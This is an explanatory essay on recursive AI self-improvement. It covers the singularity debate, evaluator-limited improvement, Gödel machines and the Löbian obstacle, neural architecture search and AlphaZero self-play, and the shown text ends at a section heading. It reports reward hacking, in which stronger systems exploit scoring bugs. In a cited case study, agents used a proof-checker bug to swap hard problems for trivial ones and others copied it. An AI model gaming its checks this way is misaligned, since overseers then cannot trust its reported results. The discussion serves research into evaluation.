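In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence but disputes that self-improvement would then carry it orders of magnitude further at an accelerating rate. He argues that good ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones, that a single slow component can hold back a whole process, and that energy, materials and physical laws also impose limits. He also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

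Growth that looks unstoppable can also level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's most damaging criticism concerns Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, seems to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it cannot show what happens after many rounds of design. He also argues that the example does not separate intelligence from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries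 may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Finally, he notes that it is not clear that the machines Turing designed could design anything. Thorstad is right on this last point, because a chain of designers needs at least two and the example has only one.

The best reply to his wider case is that progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. Suppose each improvement takes 20 percent more research than the last but also makes the system 30 percent more productive as a researcher. The system then needs about 8 percent less computing for each improvement than for the last. If each improvement raises its productivity by only 10 percent, it needs about 9 percent more computing each time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the general point with a standard economic model of research. In the model, ideas get harder to find, but growth can still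 become explosive once AI does the research and each gain in efficiency adds to the supply of researchers.

Thorstad argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problem itself, so handing the problem to machines cannot remove it. But machines do not have to remove the difficulty if they improve faster than it grows. Most of the history he relies on, including drug development and chip-making, involves researchers whose brains stayed the same, so it is better evidence of how fast problems get harder than of how fast an improving researcher could solve them.

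The reply shows that an explosion is possible, but not that it is likely. It also defends a more modest claim than the one Thorstad criticizes, because a hundredfold gain does not require growth towards infinity. Even so, achieving that gain in three decades would take 49 generations of 10 percent each, one about every seven months, with no slowdown along the way. Thorstad accepts that proportionality may hold for a while, but nothing in Chalmers's argument shows that it would hold for that long.

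### The evidence the view needs

This view requires recursive gains that persist over several generations. A series of ever stronger systems is not enough to establish such gains, because all three rows of the table contain such a series. Establishing them takes two kinds of measurement.

One test extends the equal-terms comparison of old and new improvers to several generations, all working on the same old system. In the other, each designer tries to improve its own code. The fourth designer might find twice as much improvement in the old system as the first did, but less in its own code, because earlier designers have already made the easy improvements there. Design ability would then have risen, but not fast enough to keep the gains growing.

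Telling the three rows apart takes several generations because they start out so close together. After three steps they are at 133, 130 and 127, and noise in a benchmark could easily hide differences that small. After ten steps they are at 259, 200 and 165.

Researchers would also have to hold outside inputs steady or correct for changes in them. If a company gives each new generation of models more computing power, data and engineers, its gains could grow by 10 percent each generation even if the models had become no better at research.

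## The view that improvement goes only as far as it can be checked

The third view is that a system can repeatedly produce successors better than itself without getting the extra ability from anyone else, but only while its evaluator can tell which candidates are better.

The view relies on the fact that recognising a good answer is often much easier than producing one. Finding the two factors of 8,051 by trial division takes 23 divisions, even using only primes, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A system that proposes many candidates and keeps the ones that pass a check can therefore beat its own typical attempt. A successor trained on those candidates may then do as well on its first try.

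### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a language model answers a certain kind of problem correctly 5 percent of the time. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. With an exact evaluator, which passes every right answer and no wrong ones, the model and evaluator together solve 92 percent of the problems, although the model has learned nothing.

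Suppose a model answers correctly 5 percent of the time, and the evaluator passes every right answer but also 5 percent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, all 500 right answers pass, and so do 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones. Only 51 percent of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts does not help, because the first answer to pass still has a 51 percent chance of being right.

Retraining does help. If developers train a successor to reproduce the accepted answers, it will be right 51 percent of the time, and they can then filter its answers in the same way. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by

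(share of right answers that pass) / (share of wrong answers that pass),

which here is 1/0.05, or 20. The odds go from 1:19 to 20:19 and then to 400:19, so accuracy rises from 5 percent to 51 and then to 95.

An evaluator that also rejects half of the right answers multiplies the odds by only 10. Accuracy then rises to 34, 84 and 98 percent over three rounds, so the successor needs about one extra round. Retraining changes nothing if right and wrong answers pass equally often, and it makes the model worse if wrong answers pass more often.

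*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained neural networks on arithmetic answers from another network. Without a filter, the successors did worse than the original network, even with 50 times as many examples as it had been trained on. When an exact evaluator selected the examples, accuracy nearly doubled.

### Random and systematic errors

The rise to 95 percent depends on the assumption that the evaluator's mistakes are random, so that a wrong answer has an independent 5 percent chance of passing each time it appears. If so, checking every accepted answer a second time would work as well as another round of training.

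But a fixed set of software tests gives the same program the same result every time. If 5 percent of wrong answers always pass, the first round still raises accuracy to 51 percent. After that, the successor gives only answers that pass, so the tests have nothing left to filter out and accuracy stays at 51 percent.

Such errors can also cluster on particular problems. Suppose the evaluator is exact on nine-tenths of the problems, but on the remaining tenth it accepts both the right answer and the one wrong answer that the model tends to give. All the model's answers to those problems pass, so it never improves on them and remains right 5 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy cannot rise above 90.5 percent, even though its score from the evaluator reaches 100 percent. Only a *held-out test*, one not used to produce or select the successor, would reveal the difference.

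Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the effect of random evaluator errors on reinforcement learning. In their model, the outcome depends on the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If the difference is positive, accuracy on a problem climbs towards 100 percent however noisy the evaluator is, and if it is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. Noise can still slow learning a great deal. Late in training, ten times as much training cuts the remaining errors about a hundredfold with an exact evaluator, but only tenfold with one that randomly rejects some right answers. When they trained a language model to write Python and added artificial errors to its rewards, its accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell as they had predicted.

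When a checker systematically accepts wrong answers, learning can plateau early or collapse completely, rather than just slow down. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues that produced this range of outcomes. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not on their overall rate. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reports a similar problem when a model is repeatedly retrained on filtered data. Filtering helps at first, but the model eventually converges on what the evaluator's knowledge implies, and a biased evaluator steers it away from the truth.

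### Proof as the evaluator

The strictest evaluator is mathematical proof, since a valid proof rules out every exception as long as its assumptions are true. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving program that relies on it. One part of the program works on its tasks while another looks for useful rewrites of any part of the program, including the search itself. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its environment, and with a *utility function*, a formula that scores how well things turn out. It makes a rewrite only after proving that

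utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing to search.

The right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite the search might find later. So if the axioms are consistent, making a rewrite that passes is better than waiting for an alternative. The machine does not need to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment the change takes.

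Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, partly because of the time it would need to find proofs. Schmidhuber's initial search tries out programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰. Even if that program could write the proof in a millionth of a second, the search might take three million years to produce it. The machine could in principle switch to a faster search, but it would first have to find that improvement using the slow search. However fast the search became, some useful rewrites would remain out of reach because the machine could not prove that they were useful. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

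MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013) describes Steunebrink's progress toward building a Gödel machine. He had written a system in which a program could interrupt and inspect itself about 50 million times a second, but he still had to prove things about it. The theorem prover would have to reason about code that was running at the time, contained the prover itself, and had limited resources. He also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible logical obstacle.

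### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a system A acts only on what it can prove in a formal theory T, and is considering whether to build a smarter successor, B, that follows the same rule. A cannot check each of B's future actions in advance. As Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares point out in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a system that could predict its successor in such detail would already be as smart as the successor. A therefore needs a general argument:

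1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does will be safe.

A cannot generally prove the second step, even though it already relies on T. Löb's theorem states that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", T can also prove P. So A can establish the second step for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. If T could prove the step for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would not show that any action is safe.

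A system can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory, if its own theory can prove the weaker one reliable. That successor would then need an even weaker theory for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds that a machine considering a change to its own code cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. It suggests limiting which parts of the code the machine may rewrite.

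This is consistent with Schmidhuber's result, which concerns only rewrites the machine has already proved useful, but it makes those proofs harder to find whenever a rewrite would leave later decisions to a new proof searcher.

One way round the obstacle is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two systems for reasoning about knowledge and belief that avoid the contradiction. Another way is to stop requiring certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch two proofs that, under certain conditions, an agent has no reason to modify itself. The first covers an agent that fixes its entire plan in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later version's new reasoning. The second allows separate decisions but rules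 out cases where the agent's choices don't fit together, which the researchers call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Neither proof addresses whether a redesigned successor would be better.

### Why current systems use tests

Zhang and colleagues, who compared language models with von Neumann's automata, report that today's self-improving systems use statistical tests instead of the Gödel machine's proofs. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, relies on benchmarks.

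There is provably no general procedure for deciding whether a change to a program is an improvement, but a machine can still prove that particular changes are. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can write down suitable axioms for most of what language models do. To prove that a new model gives better medical advice, one would need an exact definition of better advice and a theory of how billions of parameters produce it and how patients respond. Testing the model requires only some cases and a way to score its answers.

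Smaller gains take more test tasks to detect, and halving the gain quadruples the number needed. Suppose a model solves 50 percent of tasks and its successor solves 52 percent. If each attempts a separate set of 100 tasks, chance alone will typically shift the measured difference by about 7 percentage points. To reduce that shift to 1 point, which is small enough to detect the gain, each model would have to attempt about 5,000 tasks.

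Proof may become practical again for changes with an exact specification, because language models can now write proofs for a small, trusted program to check. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) demonstrates this with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Users can change the interpreter's rules if they supply a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. The interpreter accepted a rule that treats a number at the start of a list as an instruction to multiply, so (2 3 4) now gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. The proof shows that a new rule preserves existing results, but someone still has to decide whether the rule is useful.

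### The evaluation problem

*From AGI to ASI* describes the lack of good enough evaluators, which it calls the "evaluation problem", as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Stronger systems quickly reach the top of fixed benchmarks, which then cannot rank them. They are also better at finding bugs in the scoring, which makes them more likely to raise their scores without the achievement the scores were meant to measure (*reward hacking*). Comparing a system's answers with human ones stops working once the system is better than people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general ability beyond human level, rather than a collection of tests for separate skills.

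The paper replies that AI can help build the evaluators. AI systems could set problems for one another, compete or help human judges work faster. Developers could also measure progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, but the feedback would be infrequent.

The paper describes a case study by Paglieri and colleagues that offers some support for using AI as a monitor. The researchers had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott. The researchers believe the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach the experimenters. The objectors could do neither in the study, so this is untested.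 The case also shows that an evaluator based on proof is only as reliable as the software that checks the proofs.

Adding evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. If two evaluators each pass 5 percent of wrong answers independently, together they will pass only 0.25 percent, and each round of retraining will multiply the odds of a right answer by 400 instead of 20. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when a model helps to build its own evaluator, because the two may have the same blind spots. However, *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* proves that a model that checks its own reasoning will improve if its checking errors stay within certain bounds.

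### What would count against the view

The view risks becoming circular, because its defenders can call the improvement checkable after any success and uncheckable after any failure. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the evaluator before they train the successor.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* shows how to predict where training on programming tasks will reward faulty solutions. Before training a small language model, Zhang sampled 16 of its solutions to each task and counted those that passed the standard tests but failed a much larger set. The counts predicted this well, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

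Zhang then trained the model on 250 tasks in two separate runs, one with the standard tests (about three per task) and one with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. After 400 training steps, the model trained with more tests was only 0.2 percentage points ahead on held-out tasks. This counts against a simple version of the view, in which better checking always produces more ability. But the model was small and the training was short. The faulty programs mostly repeated mistakes the model had made before training, and they did not become more common. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if a stronger model trained for long enough to reach the limit set by its tests.

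Improvement can also stop far below the limit set by the evaluator, even while the evaluator is still working perfectly. Rad and colleagues point out that training of this kind cannot reinforce an answer that the model never proposes. If the right answer turns up once in a billion attempts, even an exact evaluator must check a billion candidates on average to find it.

Continued improvement with an evaluator that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones would challenge this view more directly. Zhang cites an apparent example, in which Shao and colleagues greatly improved a model's results on a set of mathematics problems by giving it random rewards. The gain came from a bias in the training algorithm, and training most likely strengthened useful habits the model already had. If random rewards kept producing gains on held-out problems round after round, both that explanation and the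 view itself would become hard to maintain.

The view could also be correct but unimportant. If each generation of systems built evaluators that caught mistakes earlier evaluators had missed, with no increase in human help or outside information, the limit on improvement would rise as the systems improved. Researchers could look for this by independently establishing which answers in a set are right, then testing each generation's evaluators on that set.

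## Neural architecture search and who does the designing

The *architecture* of a neural network is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. Training adjusts the network's parameters, not its architecture, and until about 2016 people designed nearly all good architectures by trial and error. In neural architecture search, a program proposes networks and evaluates each one by building it, training it, and measuring how often it is right on examples it has not seen. By 2018, such programs had produced image classifiers that beat the best published human designs. Researchers have argued since about how much of the designing the programs did.

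### Zoph and Le's controller

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, started the modern work on the subject at Google. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs that each show one of ten kinds of object. Their networks were *convolutional*, which means that each layer slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. The search repeats four steps:

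1. A small network, the controller, writes a description of a new network one choice at a time. For each layer it chooses the height, width and number of the filters, and which earlier layers to take input from.
2. The program builds this network and trains it from scratch on 45,000 images.
3. It measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images. The cube of that accuracy is the controller's reward.
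4. It adjusts the controller's parameters to make the choices behind well-rewarded networks more likely.

The fourth step is reinforcement learning. If the controller made choices *a*₁ to *a*ₜ and the resulting network earned a reward *R*, the program moves the controller's parameters in the direction

(*R* − *b*) ∇ log *P*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ),

averaged over a batch of networks. *P* is the probability that the controller gave to that series of choices, ∇ marks the direction that raises it fastest, and *b* is a running average of earlier rewards. Subtracting *b* means that a network has to beat the recent average before its choices become more likely.

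In the first experiments, the controller had four options each for filter height, filter width and number of filters, or 64 combinations per layer. A 15-layer network could take more than 10²⁷ forms, not counting the connections. The controller tried 12,800 networks, with 800 training at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives the running time as two weeks, but a later paper by Zoph's group gives 28 days.

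The final network misclassified 3.65 percent of the test images, compared with 3.74 percent for a comparable human-designed network called DenseNet. A newer version of DenseNet had already reached 3.46 percent.

People did part of this work by hand. The controller's best design had an error rate of 4.47 percent, and Zoph and Le lowered it to 3.65 percent by adding 40 filters to every layer. They had also decided where to put two layers that shrink the image. In an earlier experiment, they also let the controller choose how far each filter moves at a time, and the error rate rose from 5.50 to 6.01 percent.

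### NASNet and AmoebaNet

The standard test of image recognition at the time was ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Searching on it directly would have taken too much computation, so Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, had a controller design two small modules, or cells, on CIFAR-10. They then stacked copies of the cells in a layout they had fixed beforehand and trained the result on ImageNet. The search took four days on 500 GPUs. The largest network, NASNet-A, classified 82.7 percent of images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design. An unpublished human design, SENet, matched that accuracy but needed about 1.8 times as much computation per image.

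In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues replaced the controller with a simple form of evolution. Their program kept a population of 100 networks. In each cycle it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate one, changed one connection or operation at random, trained the copy and discarded the oldest network in the population. After about a week on 450 GPUs it had tried 20,000 networks. The best design, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8 percent at roughly the size of the largest NASNet. The researchers then enlarged it until they ran out of memory, and at 469 million parameters it set a record of 83.9 percent. Other networks have long since overtaken both designs.

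### A designer that never sees an image

Zoph and Le's controller has two layers of 35 units and cannot classify images, since its only input is a score for each network it describes. AmoebaNet's search used no controller, only random changes and a rule for keeping the better results. Both cases show a task gain, because later networks classified images better than earlier ones. In both, the designer was weaker than the networks it produced and, as in biological evolution, did not need the ability it gave them.

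But the networks contributed only their scores to the search and did not design other networks. The controller got better at proposing networks during a run because a fixed learning rule adjusted it.

Zoph and Le also had their controller design a *recurrent cell*, a module for processing sequences, and tested it on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. A model built with the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.) The new cell also outperformed the LSTM, the widely used recurrent cell from which they had built the controller. They did not test for a recursive gain, which they could have done by rebuilding the controller with the new cell and checking whether it found good networks with less computation.

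The controller that designed NASNet a year later was still an LSTM. Its search was about seven times as efficient as the original, but Zoph and colleagues attribute that to the new search space, which people had designed.

### Random search in the same space

The *search space* is the set of designs that a search can propose. If most designs in it are good, even a poor search method can find a good one. Researchers can test for this by training designs drawn at random from the space and comparing the best of them with the design the search found.

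Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, refined random search by training many random designs briefly, keeping the best quarter, training those four times as long, and repeating the process. On CIFAR-10, the winner had an error rate of 2.85 percent, against a published 2.89 percent for ENAS, a leading search method that used a trained controller. On the Penn Treebank, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4 and ENAS 56.3. Another leading method, DARTS, did better than both, with 55.7.

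Earlier papers had made random search look much worse, partly because they tested so few random designs. On the Penn Treebank, one paper had tested a single design and another had tested eight, while Li and Talwalkar's program tested more than 300 in the same computing time as DARTS. They also found that none of 12 recent papers gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly. A second version of their own random search scored 55.5, a record for an automated method, but scored a worse 56.5 when they repeated it with different random numbers.

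Random search does so well because a few hundred random designs are likely to include one near the top of the space. If a researcher would be satisfied with any design in the best 1 percent, the chance that 300 random designs include at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. The quality of that top 1 percent depends on the people who defined the space.

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared the networks found by each of eight search methods with random networks from the same search space, training both in the same way on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the random networks did better on average. The largest gain from searching on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, while switching from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate one added more than 3 points.

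Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS searches. The worst classified 96.18 percent of images correctly and the best 97.56 percent. Even a perfect search of those 214 would have gained only about half a point over the average. Retraining the same design from a different random start changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. Accuracies this close together are of little use for judging a search method. Yang and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and others found that experts had engineered the search spaces of three leading methods so well that any randomly chosen design performed very well.

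NASNet's results show how much the training method can matter. A technique called cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, reduced NASNet's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 2.97 to 2.40 percent. Without cutout, a human-designed network of about the same size had a lower error rate than NASNet, at 2.86 percent.

### How people design the search space

Researchers designed NASNet's search space so that every cell took its input from the two cells before it and combined exactly five pairs of operations. They chose the 13 available operations because these were already common in human-designed networks. The controller could arrange these operations in new ways but could not create new ones.

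Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, went further and did almost no searching. They used three standard methods from graph theory to generate random wiring patterns, and turned each pattern into a network by placing the same operation at every node. Networks from the best generator averaged 79.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.1 percent for ResNet-50, a well-known human design that uses about the same amount of computation. Accuracy varied very little among networks from that generator. The choice of generator mattered more. In a test with smaller networks, average accuracy was 70.7 percent for one generator and 73.8 percent for another.

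Xie and colleagues concluded that people had moved from designing networks to designing the procedure that generates them. This is one case of the view that extra ability comes from outside the system, and the evidence mostly supports that view for these search spaces.

Search still helped somewhat. With equal computation, NASNet's controller found a network more than 1 percentage point better than random search did on CIFAR-10 after brief training. Evolution also beat random search in the AmoebaNet experiments, which ran each method five times. Li and Talwalkar object that these comparisons trained every random design for the full search schedule, when stopping the poor ones early would have let random search try many more. But *To Share or Not To Share* (2020), which gave each method the same amount of time, found that AmoebaNet's kind of evolution improved on random search fairly consistently.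 Faster methods that let candidate networks share parameters rarely did much better than random search, and were sometimes worse. The randomly wired networks fell 0.7 to 1.3 points short of the best networks found by search at the largest sizes, although they used about two-thirds of the computation and less training.

### AutoML-Zero and spaces with few good designs

If random search performs well because of human choices, it should perform worse when people make fewer of them. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *AutoML-Zero* by searching for entire learning algorithms instead of arrangements of ready-made layers. Their programs could use 65 basic operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. They chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts. Each program had three parts, which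 set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. All three started empty, and an evolutionary search filled them in.

Good programs were extremely rare, even for the simple task of fitting a straight-line relationship. Only about one random program in 10 million did as well as the standard method, although the researchers had narrowed the space to help random search. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its lead grew as tasks got harder. On a task that required a small neural network, random search found nothing. Evolution found both the network and the standard method for training it, *backpropagation*, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error.

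In a larger experiment, the researchers used evolution to search for programs that could tell two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart. The best program classified 84.06 percent of new images correctly, compared with 82.22 percent for a hand-designed two-layer network. They spent as much computation on tuning the network as on finding and tuning the program. The evolved program also did better on three other image datasets.

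The evolved algorithm used several techniques that people had already invented, including adding noise to the input and combining the parameters from different stages of training. Rediscovering them did not advance the field, but the search had not been given them as options. The results also depended on the length of training. When training was short, all 30 runs produced algorithms with a learning rate that shrinks over time, a standard human technique. With ten times as much training, only 3 of 30 did.

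People still shaped the result. They chose the three-part structure, and before the final test they had to find and rewrite lines of code that worked only by coincidence on the original tasks. The search space also excluded convolution, which every leading image classifier of the time used. The search by Real and colleagues therefore beat only a simple human design. Their experiment is good evidence that search can do real design work, but it leaves open whether search could match decades of human research without starting from its results.

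### DiscoRL's learning rule

DiscoRL, a project at Google DeepMind, made that comparison with much stronger human designs. It sought to discover the rule by which a reinforcement-learning system, or agent, changes after each experience. People normally write such rules as equations. Many of them train the agent to predict its *value*, the total reward it can expect from a given situation. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of the project, called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic ideas such as value.

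In the newer system, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe in *disco rl* and in an article in *Nature*, a neural network replaces the equations. This *meta-network* serves as the learning rule for many agents playing different games. It starts out random, so at first it is useless. The program repeatedly calculates how to change the meta-network so that agents trained with it would score higher, then makes the change. Each agent also makes extra predictions to which the researchers assigned no meaning. During training, these came to reflect useful things, such as large rewards that were about to arrive.

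The researchers found the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. According to the *Paper Notes* on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it averaged 13.86 on those games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, and beat every earlier hand-designed rule. This was not a held-out test, because the same games had shaped the rule. The better evidence is that the rule also performed well in games not used to discover it, some of which looked completely different and gave the agent different actions to choose from. They found a second rule, Disco103, using a wider range of games, and it performed even better.

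DiscoRL weakens the claim that people always do the important part of the design in advance. Its developers supplied the games, the scoring and the general form of the agents, but did not build the learning rule from parts they already knew to work. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, warn that researchers have rarely compared different ways of discovering such rules, so it is less clear how much DiscoRL's particular method contributed.

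DiscoRL also comes closer to recursive gain than NASNet did, because a better learning rule makes later agents learn better, while an image classifier cannot help build the next classifier. But the procedure that discovered the rule was hand-designed and stayed the same, and Disco103 improved on Disco57 because people added more games.

### Language models as architects

Since 2025, much of the work on architecture search has used language models, which can write the code for a new architecture instead of choosing from a list. Some systems use them to make the changes in an evolutionary search, as AlphaEvolve does for programs in general. Others divide the work among several agents.

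ASI-Arch belongs to the second group. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used it to search for better forms of *linear attention*. Most language models use attention that stores information about every earlier word, so their memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that the designs differ mainly in what the summary holds, how new text changes it and how the model reads from it. In ASI-Arch, one agent proposes a design, a second writes and tests the code, and a third analyses the result to inform later proposals.

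The system ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures that Xu and colleagues describe as state of the art. Humans designed both DeltaNet and Mamba2, and the system's best architecture improved on DeltaNet by almost three times as much as Mamba2 did.

That is impressive if it holds up, but it is hard to interpret. A gain three times as large as another may still be small, and choosing the best of many noisy results exaggerates the gain. If all 1,773 designs were really only as good as DeltaNet, and random variation had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best would still be likely to look more than 0.3 points better. Retraining the winner from several new starting points would remove this effect.

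The number of successful designs grew with the computation spent, and the researchers present this trend as a law of discovery. The third problem is that random search would produce the same pattern. About 6 percent of ASI-Arch's experiments led to a successful design. If random designs succeeded at the same rate, doubling the number of experiments would double the number of discoveries without any improvement in the designer. If the designer were improving, its success rate would rise against a fixed standard.

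It is also harder to say what people supplied. A language model has learned from thousands of human papers about architectures, so it may favour designs that resemble good ones even when it can write almost any code. In *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), the agents search a wider space than earlier methods did, but they also consult a library of human research on the subject. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model takes over defining the search space, the job that Xie and colleagues said people had kept. The model first proposes and tests complete networks. The system then splits a good one into slots, lists several alternatives for each slot, and passes the resulting space to an ordinary search method. People still influence that space indirectly, through their published work.

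Some of these systems have beaten human experts on small tasks. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that edits the code for training a small language model on a single GPU. The agent outperformed the experts and kept improving over a week of computation. The paper also proves that the agent converges on the best result in its "reachable configuration space", but the proof doesn't show how good the results in that space are.

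Architectures that perform best at small scale may not do so at large scale, so the more important test is whether leading models use them. The public doesn't know whether they do, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their best models. Earlier machine-found designs were useful outside the search that produced them. Zoph and Le put their recurrent cell into Google's translation system without retuning it, and the system gained half a point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely translations match human ones. A version of AmoebaNet won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet, although a person had made the last changes to it.

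### Equal computation in an unfamiliar space

To find out how much of the designing a program does, researchers would need a search space not built around known good designs. They could first sample it at random to measure how rare good designs are, as in AutoML-Zero. They would then give the search method and random search the same total computation and the same training recipe, repeat both several times, and test the winners at larger sizes on new data. Random search should be allowed to stop poor candidates early. The total must include the computation used by the search method itself. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), one run of an efficient search method took about as much computation as training 15 to 30 random networks. For language-model agents, the total should also include the computation used to generate ideas and code.

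Experiments with language-model agents need one more control, because a model can still draw on what it has read when the search space is unfamiliar. Researchers could train a model only on text written before a major human invention, such as the 2017 transformer architecture, and see whether it finds something as good. If it did so with far less computation than random search, it would be hard to credit people with the design. If random search did equally well, most of the credit would go to whoever defined the search space.

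A recursive gain requires building the discovery into the designer, so neither result would establish one. Researchers could test for one by replacing the controller's LSTM with the cell it found, or by training the controller with a learning rule like DiscoRL's, and then measuring how much computation the next discovery takes.

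## Self-play: how AlphaZero trained a stronger version of itself

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself, so each version produces the training data for the next. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, and later that year AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Both programs began with random moves, used no human games and became stronger than any human player.

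### One training cycle

AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs. For any board position, it gives a probability to each legal move and estimates the position's value, which is the expected result for the player whose turn it is. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training starts with random parameters, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

To choose a move, the program runs a *tree search*, which uses the network to explore how the game might continue. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates this position or, if the game is over, the rules determine the result. The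 search then updates the average result for every move along that line.

At each position on the way, the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest score

*Q*(*a*) + *k* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

- *Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions that the search has evaluated after *a*, or zero if it has not tried *a*.
- *P*(*a*) is the probability that the network gives to *a*.
- *N*(*a*) is the number of earlier simulations that took *a* from this position, and *N* is the total for all moves.
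- *k* is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

The first part of the score favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves the network gives a high probability, but it shrinks as the search tries a move more often, which leads the search to try other moves too.

The search then converts its counts into probabilities, written *π*. A move that received 400 of the 1,600 simulations gets a probability of 25 percent. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picked moves at random with these probabilities to keep its games varied. After that, it played the most explored move. It also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search might try any legal move.

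When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Each position in the game becomes a training example. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the *loss*, a measure of its error:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term measures how far the network's value *v* is from the result. The second, summed over all moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities *p* match those of the search. The third is a small penalty on large parameters, scaled by *c*, that makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. The updated network then plays the next games.

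### A position with two moves

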